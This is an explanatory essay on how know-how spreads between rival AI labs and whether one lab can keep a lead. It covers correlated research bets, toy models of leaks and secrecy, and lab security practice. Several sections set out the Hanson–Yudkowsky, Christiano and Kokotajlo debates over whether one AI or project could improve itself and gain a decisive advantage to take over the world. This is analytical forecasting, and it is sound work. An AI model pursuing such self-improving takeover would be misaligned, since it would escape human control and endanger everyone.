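# How researcher mobility, publications and leaks correlate the strategies of rival AI labs

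## How ideas move between AI companies, and what correlated search means

The few companies that train the world's most capable AI models compete hard for customers, money and staff, but they also constantly learn from one another. Researchers change employers and gossip, papers and model files go online, and companies study their rivals' product launches. Economists call this spread of know-how from one firm to others diffusion. It may lead the companies to look for progress in the same places, so that they succeed or stall together, and it may keep any one company's lead short. Either effect can happen without the other, though people often conflate them.

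### The labs and what they have to learn

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the best current capability. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the US frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The November ranking in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) has one model from each in the top three. Meta and SpaceX, the maker of Grok, were closing in by August, according to *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (Axios, 2026). In China, Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. Many Chinese labs release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. Follower labs, which are somewhat behind the leaders, often publish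 the most.

An AI company could learn from a rival how to build and train a model, and which experiments failed. A language model begins as a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. The lab then trains it further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Each stage involves hundreds of decisions. The lab has to choose the architecture, or layout of the network, and the training recipe, which covers the order of the stages, their settings and how to score the model's attempts. It has to choose and clean its data. It needs techniques for keeping a run stable across thousands of chips for weeks, because a run that goes wrong late wastes a great deal of compute, the computation used to train, test and run models. The lab also accumulates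 a record of what failed, and a rival would pay well for that record because it could skip those experiments.

Borrowed ideas make up much of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, the one modern model for which outsiders can count them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 17 innovations in its pretraining, of which DeepSeek developed 5 and the other 12 came from elsewhere. The borrowed share is probably higher, because developers cite their own organisation's work more readily than other people's. Outsiders can make this count because DeepSeek publishes its methods, but they can't do the same for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

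### Written and tacit knowledge

Some of this know-how can be written down completely, such as an architecture in a paper or the settings of a training run in a code file. Researchers also have tacit knowledge, which they have not written down, such as which experiments they tried and dropped, what an unhealthy training run looks like a day before it collapses, and which of forty plausible ideas deserves a week of computing time. Published papers rarely include this knowledge because they report what worked.

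Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can limit the disclosure of specific information, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that they do not stop researchers from taking tacit expertise and general methods to new jobs. Trade-secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience.

How far tacit knowledge travels is less clear. In a press article on Meta's recruiting, which Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* reprints in part, one researcher describes the "tribal knowledge" of a handful of top people as almost impossible to replicate. The same article reports that researchers from rival labs have lived in the same group houses in San Francisco and discussed papers there. Know-how may pass easily among a few dozen people who know each other, even across companies, but hardly at all to anyone else. This evidence is anecdotal, however, and comes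 from people with an interest in seeming irreplaceable.

Know-how crosses between labs by these routes:

- Researchers change employer and take their skills and memories along, as Noam Shazeer did in 2026 by leaving Google for OpenAI.
- Staff leave to found a spin-out, a new company in the same field, and start it with what they learned at the old one.
- Labs publish papers, code and model weights, although researchers who move to top firms go on to publish fewer papers, as *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* found.
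- Rumours circulate among friends, at conferences and on social media.
- Leaks carry code, documents or plans out of a company without its permission.
- Product launches show every rival what a new model can do.
- Labs buy from the same suppliers, including chip makers, cloud companies and the contractors who produce training data.
- A lab can train its own model on the outputs of a rival's, a technique called distillation.

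Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* likens frontier AI to a single connected ecosystem because the labs have so many links, including investing in one another and buying one another's services.

How much a rival learns depends on the route. A researcher who changes companies can explain how a method works and why the obvious alternatives fail, while a product launch mostly shows that something can be done. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that when one company finds a new approach, its product will not show others how to do it, but they will know that "something different is possible, and that is information." In the same interview, he repeated a rumour, based on Twitter posts, that Google's Gemini team had found a way to get more out of pretraining. Such a rumour might be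 enough to make a rival reopen a line of work it had given up, even without details of the method.

### Copying before the result and copying after it

Correlated search means that labs choose the same research directions, so they tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a lab may hear that a competitor is investing in an untested method and invest in it too. Fast following means that a lab copies a result soon after a rival has found it. This shrinks the rival's lead, but the two labs may have been pursuing quite different directions when the rival found the result.

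The spread of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, looks like fast following. According to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), OpenAI's o1 was the only such model at the start of 2025, and all the AI labs developed their own during that year. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked. Sutskever says that when one company makes an advance, the others normally scramble, produce something similar after a while, and compete on price.

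The standard example of correlated search is scaling, the strategy of training ever larger models on ever more data. Sutskever told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" from about 2020 and that "everyone started to do the same thing", until the field had more companies than ideas. Sutskever expected that if the shared approach stalled, the stall would look very similar at all of them. A stall that hit every lab at about the same time would be a correlated failure. Scaling had not stalled by late 2026, when new models were still moving up the rankings every few weeks. Sutskever's own company raises money on the promise of a different technical approach, so Sutskever has a financial interest in this account.

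Scaling also shows that fast following and correlated search can overlap. When labs copied it, they had good evidence that larger models did better at the sizes already tried, but no evidence about the next size up. Each lab was therefore both copying a known result and betting that it would hold at a larger size. Fast following can also lead to correlated search later. After o1, once every lab had a reasoning model, every lab also had a reason to spend its next year improving reinforcement learning.

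Labs' searches can also be correlated without any copying. Two companies that use the same chips and chase the same benchmark scores may independently settle on the same idea. In that case, stopping every leak would not make their choices differ. But knowing what a rival is doing sometimes pushes a lab to do something else. Sutskever said of AI agents that can see one another's work that the natural response to competition is to try to be different. Whether firms behave this way depends on what they gain by it, not only on what they know about each other.

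### Five labs and one breakthrough

Correlated research can lower the chance that any lab makes a breakthrough. Suppose five labs each pursue one research idea this year, and each idea has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough. If the ideas are different and succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. If all five labs pursue the same idea, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance of a breakthrough falls to 20%.

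| Outcome | Five separate bets | One shared bet |
|---|---|---|
| No lab succeeds | 33% | 80% |
| Exactly one lab succeeds | 41% | 0% |
| Two, three or four labs succeed | 26% | 0% |
| All five labs succeed | 0.03% | 20% |

The average number of successful labs is one in both columns. Each lab has a 20% chance either way, so a lab looking only at its own odds would see no difference. But if the labs drew fresh ideas every year on the same terms, the field's first breakthrough would take about a year and a half on average with separate bets and five years with a shared one.

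The example is deliberately stark, and two of its assumptions overstate the benefit of diversity. First, ideas are not equally good. If the best idea has a 20% chance of success and the other four have 5% each, trying all five gives about a 35% chance that at least one works, which is still better than 20%, but by much less. Second, a sound idea can fail because a lab executes it badly. Suppose the shared idea has a 40% chance of being sound, and each lab has a 50% chance of making a sound idea work. Each lab's own chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is about 39%, because the duplicated attempts guard against bad execution. When any lab succeeds, some of the others will usually fail. Real cases probably fall somewhere between the two columns.

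This bears on the old question of whether AI companies will progress smoothly together or one will suddenly jump ahead. Separate bets often produce a lone winner, 41% of the time in the example. If rivals can reproduce the winner's result within months, the field advances in frequent, modest steps and the lead changes hands. If they cannot, the winner keeps its advantage and may add a second one before anybody catches up. A shared bet produces long periods of little progress and then an abrupt rise for every company, which the public might well experience as a sudden jump even though no single company made it.

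Fast following may also change the size of each advance. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), a theoretical model of how frontiers advance, distinguishes open settings, where everyone can see the best current solution, from closed ones. Newcomers in an open setting can improve that solution in small steps, but in a closed setting only its owner can do so, and everyone else has to leap past a frontier they cannot see.

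*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its findings at once, so that all of them share one frontier of knowledge. The five labs could still each try a different idea from there.

### Two ways to measure a lead

A lead in clock time is how long a rival needs to reach the leader's current level. For instance, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. A lead in ideas is the number of useful discoveries the leader has that the rival lacks.

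When research speeds up, a leader's advantage in ideas can grow even if its lead in months stays the same. Suppose a leader makes two useful discoveries a month and a rival runs three months behind. The leader then has six ideas that the rival lacks. If the pace rises to ten discoveries a month and the rival is still three months behind, the leader has thirty. Anyone who expects AI to accelerate AI research therefore needs to know whether a "short" lead is measured in months or ideas.

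Ideas are harder to count than months because one discovery may be worth fifty small tricks. The follower will usually have found a few things the leader missed, so exchanging ideas can speed up both.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a simple model of fast following to study what happens when one side in an AI race slows down and its rival does not. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. If that fraction were 10% and both sides' own research ran at the same speed, the gap would halve in about seven months. If the leader's research ran faster, the gap would shrink or grow until diffusion offset the difference in speed and then stay constant, so diffusion would limit the lead but not eliminate it. The model treats capability as a single number, so it can represent a lab catching up but not which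 research directions the lab explores.

The fraction can also change. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a frontier company may keep some gains from spreading at all, through proprietary data, secret algorithms or methods that work only with its own mix of models and hardware.

People disagree about whether one AI lab can stay well ahead of its rivals. Some think ideas leak too quickly, and progress depends on too many of them, for any lab to pull far ahead. Others think a lab that keeps its best methods secret can preserve or even widen its lead, especially if its own models speed up its research.

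People also disagree about why the labs resemble one another. Some think labs make similar choices because they face the same conditions, such as the same chips, data and benchmarks, and would do so even if nothing leaked. Others think labs herd, each setting aside some of its own evidence to follow bets its rivals have already made.

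## The view that ideas leak too fast for anyone to pull far ahead

In late 2008, before OpenAI or DeepMind existed, the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog that no AI project was likely to leave all the others far behind. His opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought one AI might improve its own software so quickly that it would go from weak and unnoticed to ruling the world within weeks, which they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Both men expected intelligent machines to make the economy grow much faster. Hanson expected this growth to spread across many projects as they bought, shared and copied one another's improvements, while Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside a single project.

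*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* illustrates the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson with a company that acquires a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster. In Yudkowsky's view, the company takes over the world, while in Hanson's, the potion leaks or a rival buys some.

### Thousands of small insights

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps its best improvements to itself, uses them to make more, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then turned to Douglas Engelbart, who had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this large head start,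 the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

If progress comes in small steps, competitors stay close together even when nothing leaks. Suppose two labs each try 100 ideas, and each idea has an even chance of adding one point to the quality of the lab's model. Both labs will end up near 50 points, typically about 6 apart. If each lab instead tries four ideas worth 25 points each, the average is still 50, but the typical gap is about 27. If each lab also copies half of the other's successes, both gaps halve, to about 3 and 14.

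Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor beats the rest. Competitors spread out when quality depends on a few crucial choices, while leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products keep them closer together. Hanson thought that one early form of life seems to have eliminated all others, but that farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but added others, including how quickly a competitor can turn its own output into an input, and gave that one far more weight.

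Shared standards matter because a leak is useful only to someone who can understand and apply it. In his post "Shared AI Wins", Hanson argued that almost every technology starts with many different designs and then converges on one that later seems obvious. Early motorists could buy steam-powered cars, for example. Once a standard forms, competitors make small variations on it, and anyone who sticks with an odd design tends to become a minor player.

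Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He described intelligence as an average over many mental skills, each of which needs many good pieces of software, so there is no single place to improve it. A small project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, which Hanson compared to a medieval blacksmith inventing "industry" alone. Better software might help the project write still better software, but the same feedback would help everybody else. The project could isolate itself to stop outsiders from building on its work, but it would then forgo the revenue it needed to grow.

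Hanson also drew on his nine years as an AI researcher, during which he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. Those years ended around 1994, well before modern neural networks, so this is weak evidence about today's labs. In 2019, he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was still too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later.

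### No promising idea goes untried

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion with much less reliance on leaks. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. By this argument, before anyone has an AI that could take over the world, someone will have a slightly weaker one that is already transforming the economy. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, although it would be far faster than any growth in history.

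Christiano reasons that if a company can raise a given sum to train an AI that could conquer the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to spend half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, and earn extraordinary profits for six months. Because many rich companies are looking for such opportunities, the eventual leader will be only a little ahead of rivals who have been working on nearly the same thing.

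Christiano accepts that one team can leap ahead in a neglected field. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he estimated that DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero had been about ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go. But very few people had worked on Go programs, and individual programmers had written some of the best ones, so a large lab could make rapid progress just by entering the field. Christiano did not expect a lab to have the same opportunity in general-purpose AI, because companies would already be investing hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars in it.

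The argument is also specifically about companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued that one project could win a decisive lead even in a slow takeoff, reports in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that Christiano finds such a lead plausible for a major nation.

### The argument in steps

Hanson's and Christiano's reasons fit together as follows:

1. AI improves through many small innovations, so no single discovery gives its owner a decisive advantage. This is a claim about the technology, and depends on neither diffusion nor competition.
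2. Many well-funded teams try each promising idea as soon as it looks worth the cost, so someone will have built a slightly weaker version of any powerful system shortly before. This depends only on competition.
3. An innovation soon reaches other labs, because its owner sells or publishes it or because it leaks. This depends on diffusion.
4. The other labs can use it, because AI systems have converged on similar designs. This also depends on diffusion.
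5. A lab that cuts itself off to protect its innovations gives up revenue and outside help, so it falls behind a world that pools its discoveries. This depends on diffusion among everybody else.
6. Therefore the leader's edge stays small.

Christiano's argument could hold even under perfect secrecy, as long as enough rich rivals tried enough different things. If every lab neglects the same promising idea, the first one to try it may jump ahead, as DeepMind did in Go. Correlated strategies would therefore undermine the claim that competition keeps leads short. They would weaken Hanson's argument less, because the other labs could still copy the result once it leaked.

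The claim about isolation has held up least well. UberTool had to choose between hiding its tools and earning money from them. A modern AI lab can sell access to a model over the internet without revealing how it trained the model, and its researchers can read everyone else's papers without publishing their own.

### Incompatible parts and compounding insights

Yudkowsky doubted that one AI project could use parts of another's system. In 2008 nobody could buy a standard database of learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Yudkowsky expected the same barrier to stop projects from trading code improvements. An AI could rewrite its own program much more easily than it could adapt the change for an AI with a different design, so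 the gains would stay with the project that made them and compound.

Hanson replied that this variety was typical of "visionaries", who pursue incompatible approaches, and that commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. He added that an AI would need an enormous amount of content, including facts, accumulated knowledge and useful habits of attention. Loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can pool such content.

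Yudkowsky also thought that a few deep insights might matter more than any amount of content. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he guessed that about ten insights stood between existing AI and superhuman AI, or perhaps only one or two important ones. Each insight could make a project better at finding the next. Hanson had considered a similar case in 2008, in which twenty insights each doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it by about a million, which he said was still nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He saw no evidence of such a series in AI research, which he thought mostly rearranged a few old architectural ideas.

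But a lab can gain a large lead long before it can take over the world. Three secret insights of that size would make a lab eight times as effective as an otherwise equal rival. Hanson's arithmetic is evidence against a small team conquering the world from a basement, but it is much weaker evidence against one of several large companies pulling well ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky argued against Christiano in 2021 that a small technical difference can have enormous consequences. In a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction dies away if each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, and grows if it produces 1.001. If AI has a similar threshold for self-improvement, the first lab to cross it could pull far ahead of a rival that was only slightly behind. Christiano answered that an AI able to improve itself explosively in a day would come years after one that could do so in a month, so the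 slower AI would already have changed the world. Neither had direct evidence for his view of how abruptly AI would gain this ability.

Yudkowsky also denied that competition guarantees overlap between rival projects. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while most investment in transport went elsewhere, and he thought the decisive AI might likewise be a strange prototype from outside the mainstream of a crowded field. Christiano answered that such inventions usually start out too crude to matter much, and attract competitors while their makers improve them.

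Even if Hanson is right that AI projects will advance together, people may not keep up. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of one another than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the more hopeful point that gradual progress would give people time to test weaker systems and involve governments before the dangerous ones arrived.

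### How the predictions have fared

Later commentators disagree about who won the debate. One checked it prediction by prediction and put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that events had gone even further against Hanson than he had expected. The answer depends on which predictions one counts and how generously one reads them.

| Question | Who looks right so far |
|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, lead to capable AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
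| Would AI arrive before computer emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes |
| Would AI designs converge, so that improvements could spread? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would progress need vast computing power? | Hanson, who gave hardware much more weight |
| Would a few insights matter more than many small ones? | Disputed |
| Would AI need the knowledge that humans have accumulated? | Disputed |

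Convergence matters most for the leak view. AI developers have largely settled on neural networks, and mostly on one type, the transformer, which Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. A better transformer could improve language models, speech recognition and image analysis. Yudkowsky's picture of incompatible projects fit the field in 2008 but no longer does.

Some commentators still think Yudkowsky was partly right. Developers can average the weights of two models that began as the same model, but this generally fails for models trained separately, and labs mostly train new models from scratch. Methods have therefore been much easier to share between designs than learned content. Sharing methods is enough for a rival lab to catch up, but it is not the pooling of content that Hanson hoped for from projects like Cyc.

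The result on computing power supports the leak view less than it seems to. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. The need for far more hardware makes a sudden takeover by a small, unnoticed project less likely. But chips don't leak the way ideas do, so a lab with many more of them than its rivals could stay ahead even if it had no secrets.

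The history of large language models offers some support to both sides. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through about a hundred small changes, which fits Hanson's view. Others reply that the transformer was one simple idea, and that most of the later gains came from applying more computing power to it. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go without studying any human games, but language models train on a large share of everything people have written.

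Christiano's forecasts have a mixed record too. He correctly expected a huge increase in AI investment, which has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky had said his own model more or less ruled out spending on the scale Christiano described. But Christiano also expected competitors to push down the high prices Nvidia charged for its AI chips, and in late 2026 Nvidia still dominates that market. Large profits attract rivals, but they may take many years to catch up.

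### What would count for or against it

If ideas leak too fast for any lab to pull far ahead, rivals should reproduce new results within months, the gaps between the leading labs should stay narrow, and the top position should change hands often. Replication times are the most informative of these signs because they can help separate the effects of leaks from those of competition. If leaks are the main reason labs stay close, labs should copy a method much sooner when it has been published or its inventors have changed employers than when it has been kept secret. If competition is the main reason, several labs should develop even the secret methods independently at about the same time.

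Narrow gaps in public rankings are harder to interpret, because the rankings compare released products and Yudkowsky expected the decisive prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale.

Frequent changes of leader may reflect release dates more than research. Suppose two equally good labs each release a model once a year, six months apart. The newer model will usually be better, so the public lead will switch twice a year even though neither lab is ever ahead in research. The leak view would be much less plausible if one lab widened its lead over several rounds of releases, or if rivals knew what a method could do but could not reproduce it for years.

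## The view that secrecy can preserve or widen a lead

Many people who expect AI to progress gradually share Hanson's view that no single project could dominate without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a project would only have to keep more ideas secret than anyone else while using everyone's public ideas. He has since withdrawn a key step of the argument.

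### Hoarded ideas on top of public ones

In Kokotajlo's toy model, many projects look for ideas, and each chooses whether to publish or hoard what it finds. A project can use all the public ideas plus the ones it has hoarded. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 ideas a year, the leading lab finds and hoards 10, and its nearest rival finds and hoards 8. After three years the leader can use 300 ideas, the rival 294, and everyone else 270. The leader has found less than a tenth of all the ideas, yet it can use the most, and its advantage over the rival grows by two a year. The advantage would grow faster if having more ideas helped a lab find new ones, which this version of the model leaves out.

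To keep its lead through secrecy, a lab has to prevent leaks and fund itself without selling the technology it is keeping secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little when research sped up, because labs would still consist of human beings in human institutions. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still made its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. A lab may also be able to operate without selling its technology if a parent company covers its losses, as DeepMind's did when it was losing something like a billion dollars a year and had never made a profit.

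Rivals might respond by pooling their discoveries and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. Even if the rivals succeeded, their coalition would amount to a single project with a large lead.

Kokotajlo asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world. He argued that a great power thirty years ahead of the others during the Industrial Revolution could have had such an advantage, since the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If AI made change 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. He put the chance that some project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

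### The mistake about time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that the leader would have a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a lab needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

He explained the mistake with two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. Both accelerate, so the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. AI projects would behave like this if they all kept their ideas secret. If instead only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own researchers and the other 90% are public, it is as if a strong wind, blowing equally on both cars, supplied 90% of the acceleration. The leading car pulls slightly further ahead in distance,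 but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

Suppose a lab is three years ahead when each lab gains one idea a month, so it has 36 ideas its rival lacks, and research then becomes ten times faster. If both labs keep all their ideas secret, the rival stays three years behind, and the gap eventually grows to 360 ideas. If nearly all new ideas are public and each lab keeps the same small number secret, the gap stays at 36 ideas, and the rival can now gain that many in under four months. This is why Kokotajlo compared keeping a three-year lead through such a period to stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

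Kokotajlo wrote that the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion, that a decisive lead is unlikely if many projects share in the progress. He still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of the acceleration would probably be able to win one. When a reader asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, he replied "Maybe." If power does depend on the lead in ideas, the lab in the example has lost less than it seems, because it still has 36 ideas that its rival lacks.

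### How long an idea stays secret

Neither version of the toy model specifies how quickly secrets leak. The following simplified extension, which is not Kokotajlo's, adds a leak rate.

1. Suppose all researchers together find r ideas a month. The leader hoards a share a of them, its nearest rival hoards a smaller share b, and everyone can use the rest at once.
2. Each hoarded idea stays private for T months on average and then becomes public. At any time the leader therefore has about T months' worth of secrets, or a × r × T ideas, and the rival has b × r × T.
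3. Both labs can use everything public, so the gap between them is s × r × T ideas, where s = a − b.
4. Every idea becomes public eventually, so each lab's usable stock grows by r ideas a month. The rival needs (s × r × T) ÷ r months to reach the leader's present level, which is s × T.

Suppose the field finds ten ideas a month, and the leader keeps five of them secret while the rival keeps one. Then s is (5 − 1)/10, or 0.4, and if secrets last ten months, the leader is four months ahead. If research doubles in pace and secrets last just as long, the lead is still four months but represents twice as much progress.

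| | Original pace | Double pace, secrets last as long | Double pace, secrets last half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas found each month | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Months an idea stays private | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Leader's secret ideas | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Rival's secret ideas | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Lead in ideas | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Lead in months | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two right-hand columns show the main disagreement about what happens if AI speeds up research. If secrets spread mostly through people changing jobs and talking to friends, T may hardly change, and the leader's advantage in ideas grows. This is close to what Kokotajlo assumed about leaks in 2019. If faster research also helps rivals decipher one another's products, T may fall as quickly as research speeds up, and the leader gains nothing.

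The formula also gives a rough check on Kokotajlo's two cases. If the leader hoards 10% of all new ideas and its rival hoards none, a three-year lead requires secrets to last thirty years. If the leader hoards 30%, a three-year lead requires secrets to last ten years, while a four-month lead requires them to last about a year, which is demanding but not absurd.

The formula leaves out compute, so it misses any lead that comes from having more chips.

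The formula also omits independent rediscovery. A rival that finds the leader's idea on its own closes part of the gap without any leak. Rediscovery should be more common when labs explore the same directions, so correlated search can shorten leads even under perfect secrecy. An idea in a direction that nobody else is exploring may stay exclusive for much longer.

Finally, the formula treats every idea as equally valuable. A lab will presumably guard its best ideas most closely, but rivals will also try hardest to copy them, so it is unclear whether those ideas stay secret longer than average.

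### Valuable secrets, badly guarded

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI labs were leaking secrets badly but could prevent it. He worried mainly about Chinese espionage, though much of the carelessness he described would help an American rival just as much.

Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold every year. If American labs could protect these improvements, he expected them to be years ahead of Chinese labs, an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs. Secrets mattered little until about 2022, because labs published almost everything. Now that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, he expected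 them to diverge much more from one another and from open-source developers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar estimate of the pace in early 2025, saying in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the cost of producing a given level of model intelligence was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a lab four months behind needs about 1.6 times as much compute to match the leader. A tenfold advantage requires a lead of about 20 months, and a hundredfold advantage requires more than three years. Aschenbrenner's figures therefore make sense only if labs can keep their methods secret for years.

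In 2024, by Aschenbrenner's account, the AI labs were nowhere near protecting their secrets. Thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important ones, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers. People talked too freely at parties in San Francisco, and an outsider could "just look through office windows". Rivals could also hire the people who knew the secrets. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance emailed basically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper, offering them very senior jobs. He had worked inside a lab, which makes his description somewhat more credible, but he did not identify any method that a company had learned from conversations at parties.

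Aschenbrenner nevertheless thought labs could keep their secrets. Many people at a lab may know the basic idea behind a breakthrough, but probably only dozens need the details of how to implement it, and a lab could vet and closely monitor them. His example was quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street. Several people had told him they could wipe out their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms keep their edge.

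The comparison is imperfect because an AI lab has to sell the results of its methods to the public, while a trading firm doesn't. Every launch shows rivals what is possible. If a good research team can work out the details once it knows the basic idea, keeping the details secret will delay rivals only briefly.

Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons: a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose ground to its American competitors, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted it. The earlier example suggests that the slowdown may be worthwhile even for a single lab. A leader that slowed by 10% would keep 4.5 new ideas secret each month instead of 5, but it would still have 50 secrets at a time if each lasted about eleven months instead of ten. However, the lab loses speed immediately, while the benefit builds over months and depends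 on the security working.

Secrecy can also change which approach a rival pursues. Aschenbrenner writes that the physicist Enrico Fermi found in 1940 that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. Without Fermi's result, the Germans pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner says this doomed their bomb project, although historians disagree about how much the error mattered. If he is right, Fermi's silence led the Germans to a worse approach and set them back by far more than the time needed to repeat one measurement.

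Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved greatly. The four-month gap that Mozilla reported for open-weight models, many of them Chinese, fits his prediction but is weak evidence for it, because Chinese researchers may have found the same methods themselves or distilled American models.

### What labs have done about security

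Anthropic had begun to divide up its secrets before Aschenbrenner wrote. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that the company told only those who needed to know about each of its "compute multipliers", innovations that make training more efficient, so that very few employees could leak them all, though many could leak one. He thought a company of a thousand people who all knew every secret was guaranteed to have both a leaker and a spy. He admitted that some of the secrets were as short as a one-line equation, which makes them easy to carry away, and that a state determined to steal Anthropic's model weights would succeed.

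OpenAI adopted a similar policy, which it calls information tenting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees may work only on projects they are specifically cleared for. While OpenAI was developing the reasoning model o1, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that the company put fingerprint scanners on its doors and kept some computers off the internet. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. All three articles rely on one Financial Times report.

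The o1 project gives OpenAI little reason to rely on such secrecy. Tenting may have delayed the other labs, but they still had their own reasoning models by the end of 2025. Tenting also would not have prevented distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, because distillation only requires access to the product.

Tenting also left large gaps. Current and former staff described some in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one does not contain its model weights.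 In August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of the sources.

Outsiders had also reached that repository. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at the security startup Hacktron started from a bug in OpenAI's public forum and reached the company's internal code in less than 72 hours, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. They made one harmless request to change the code and stopped without reading the code itself.

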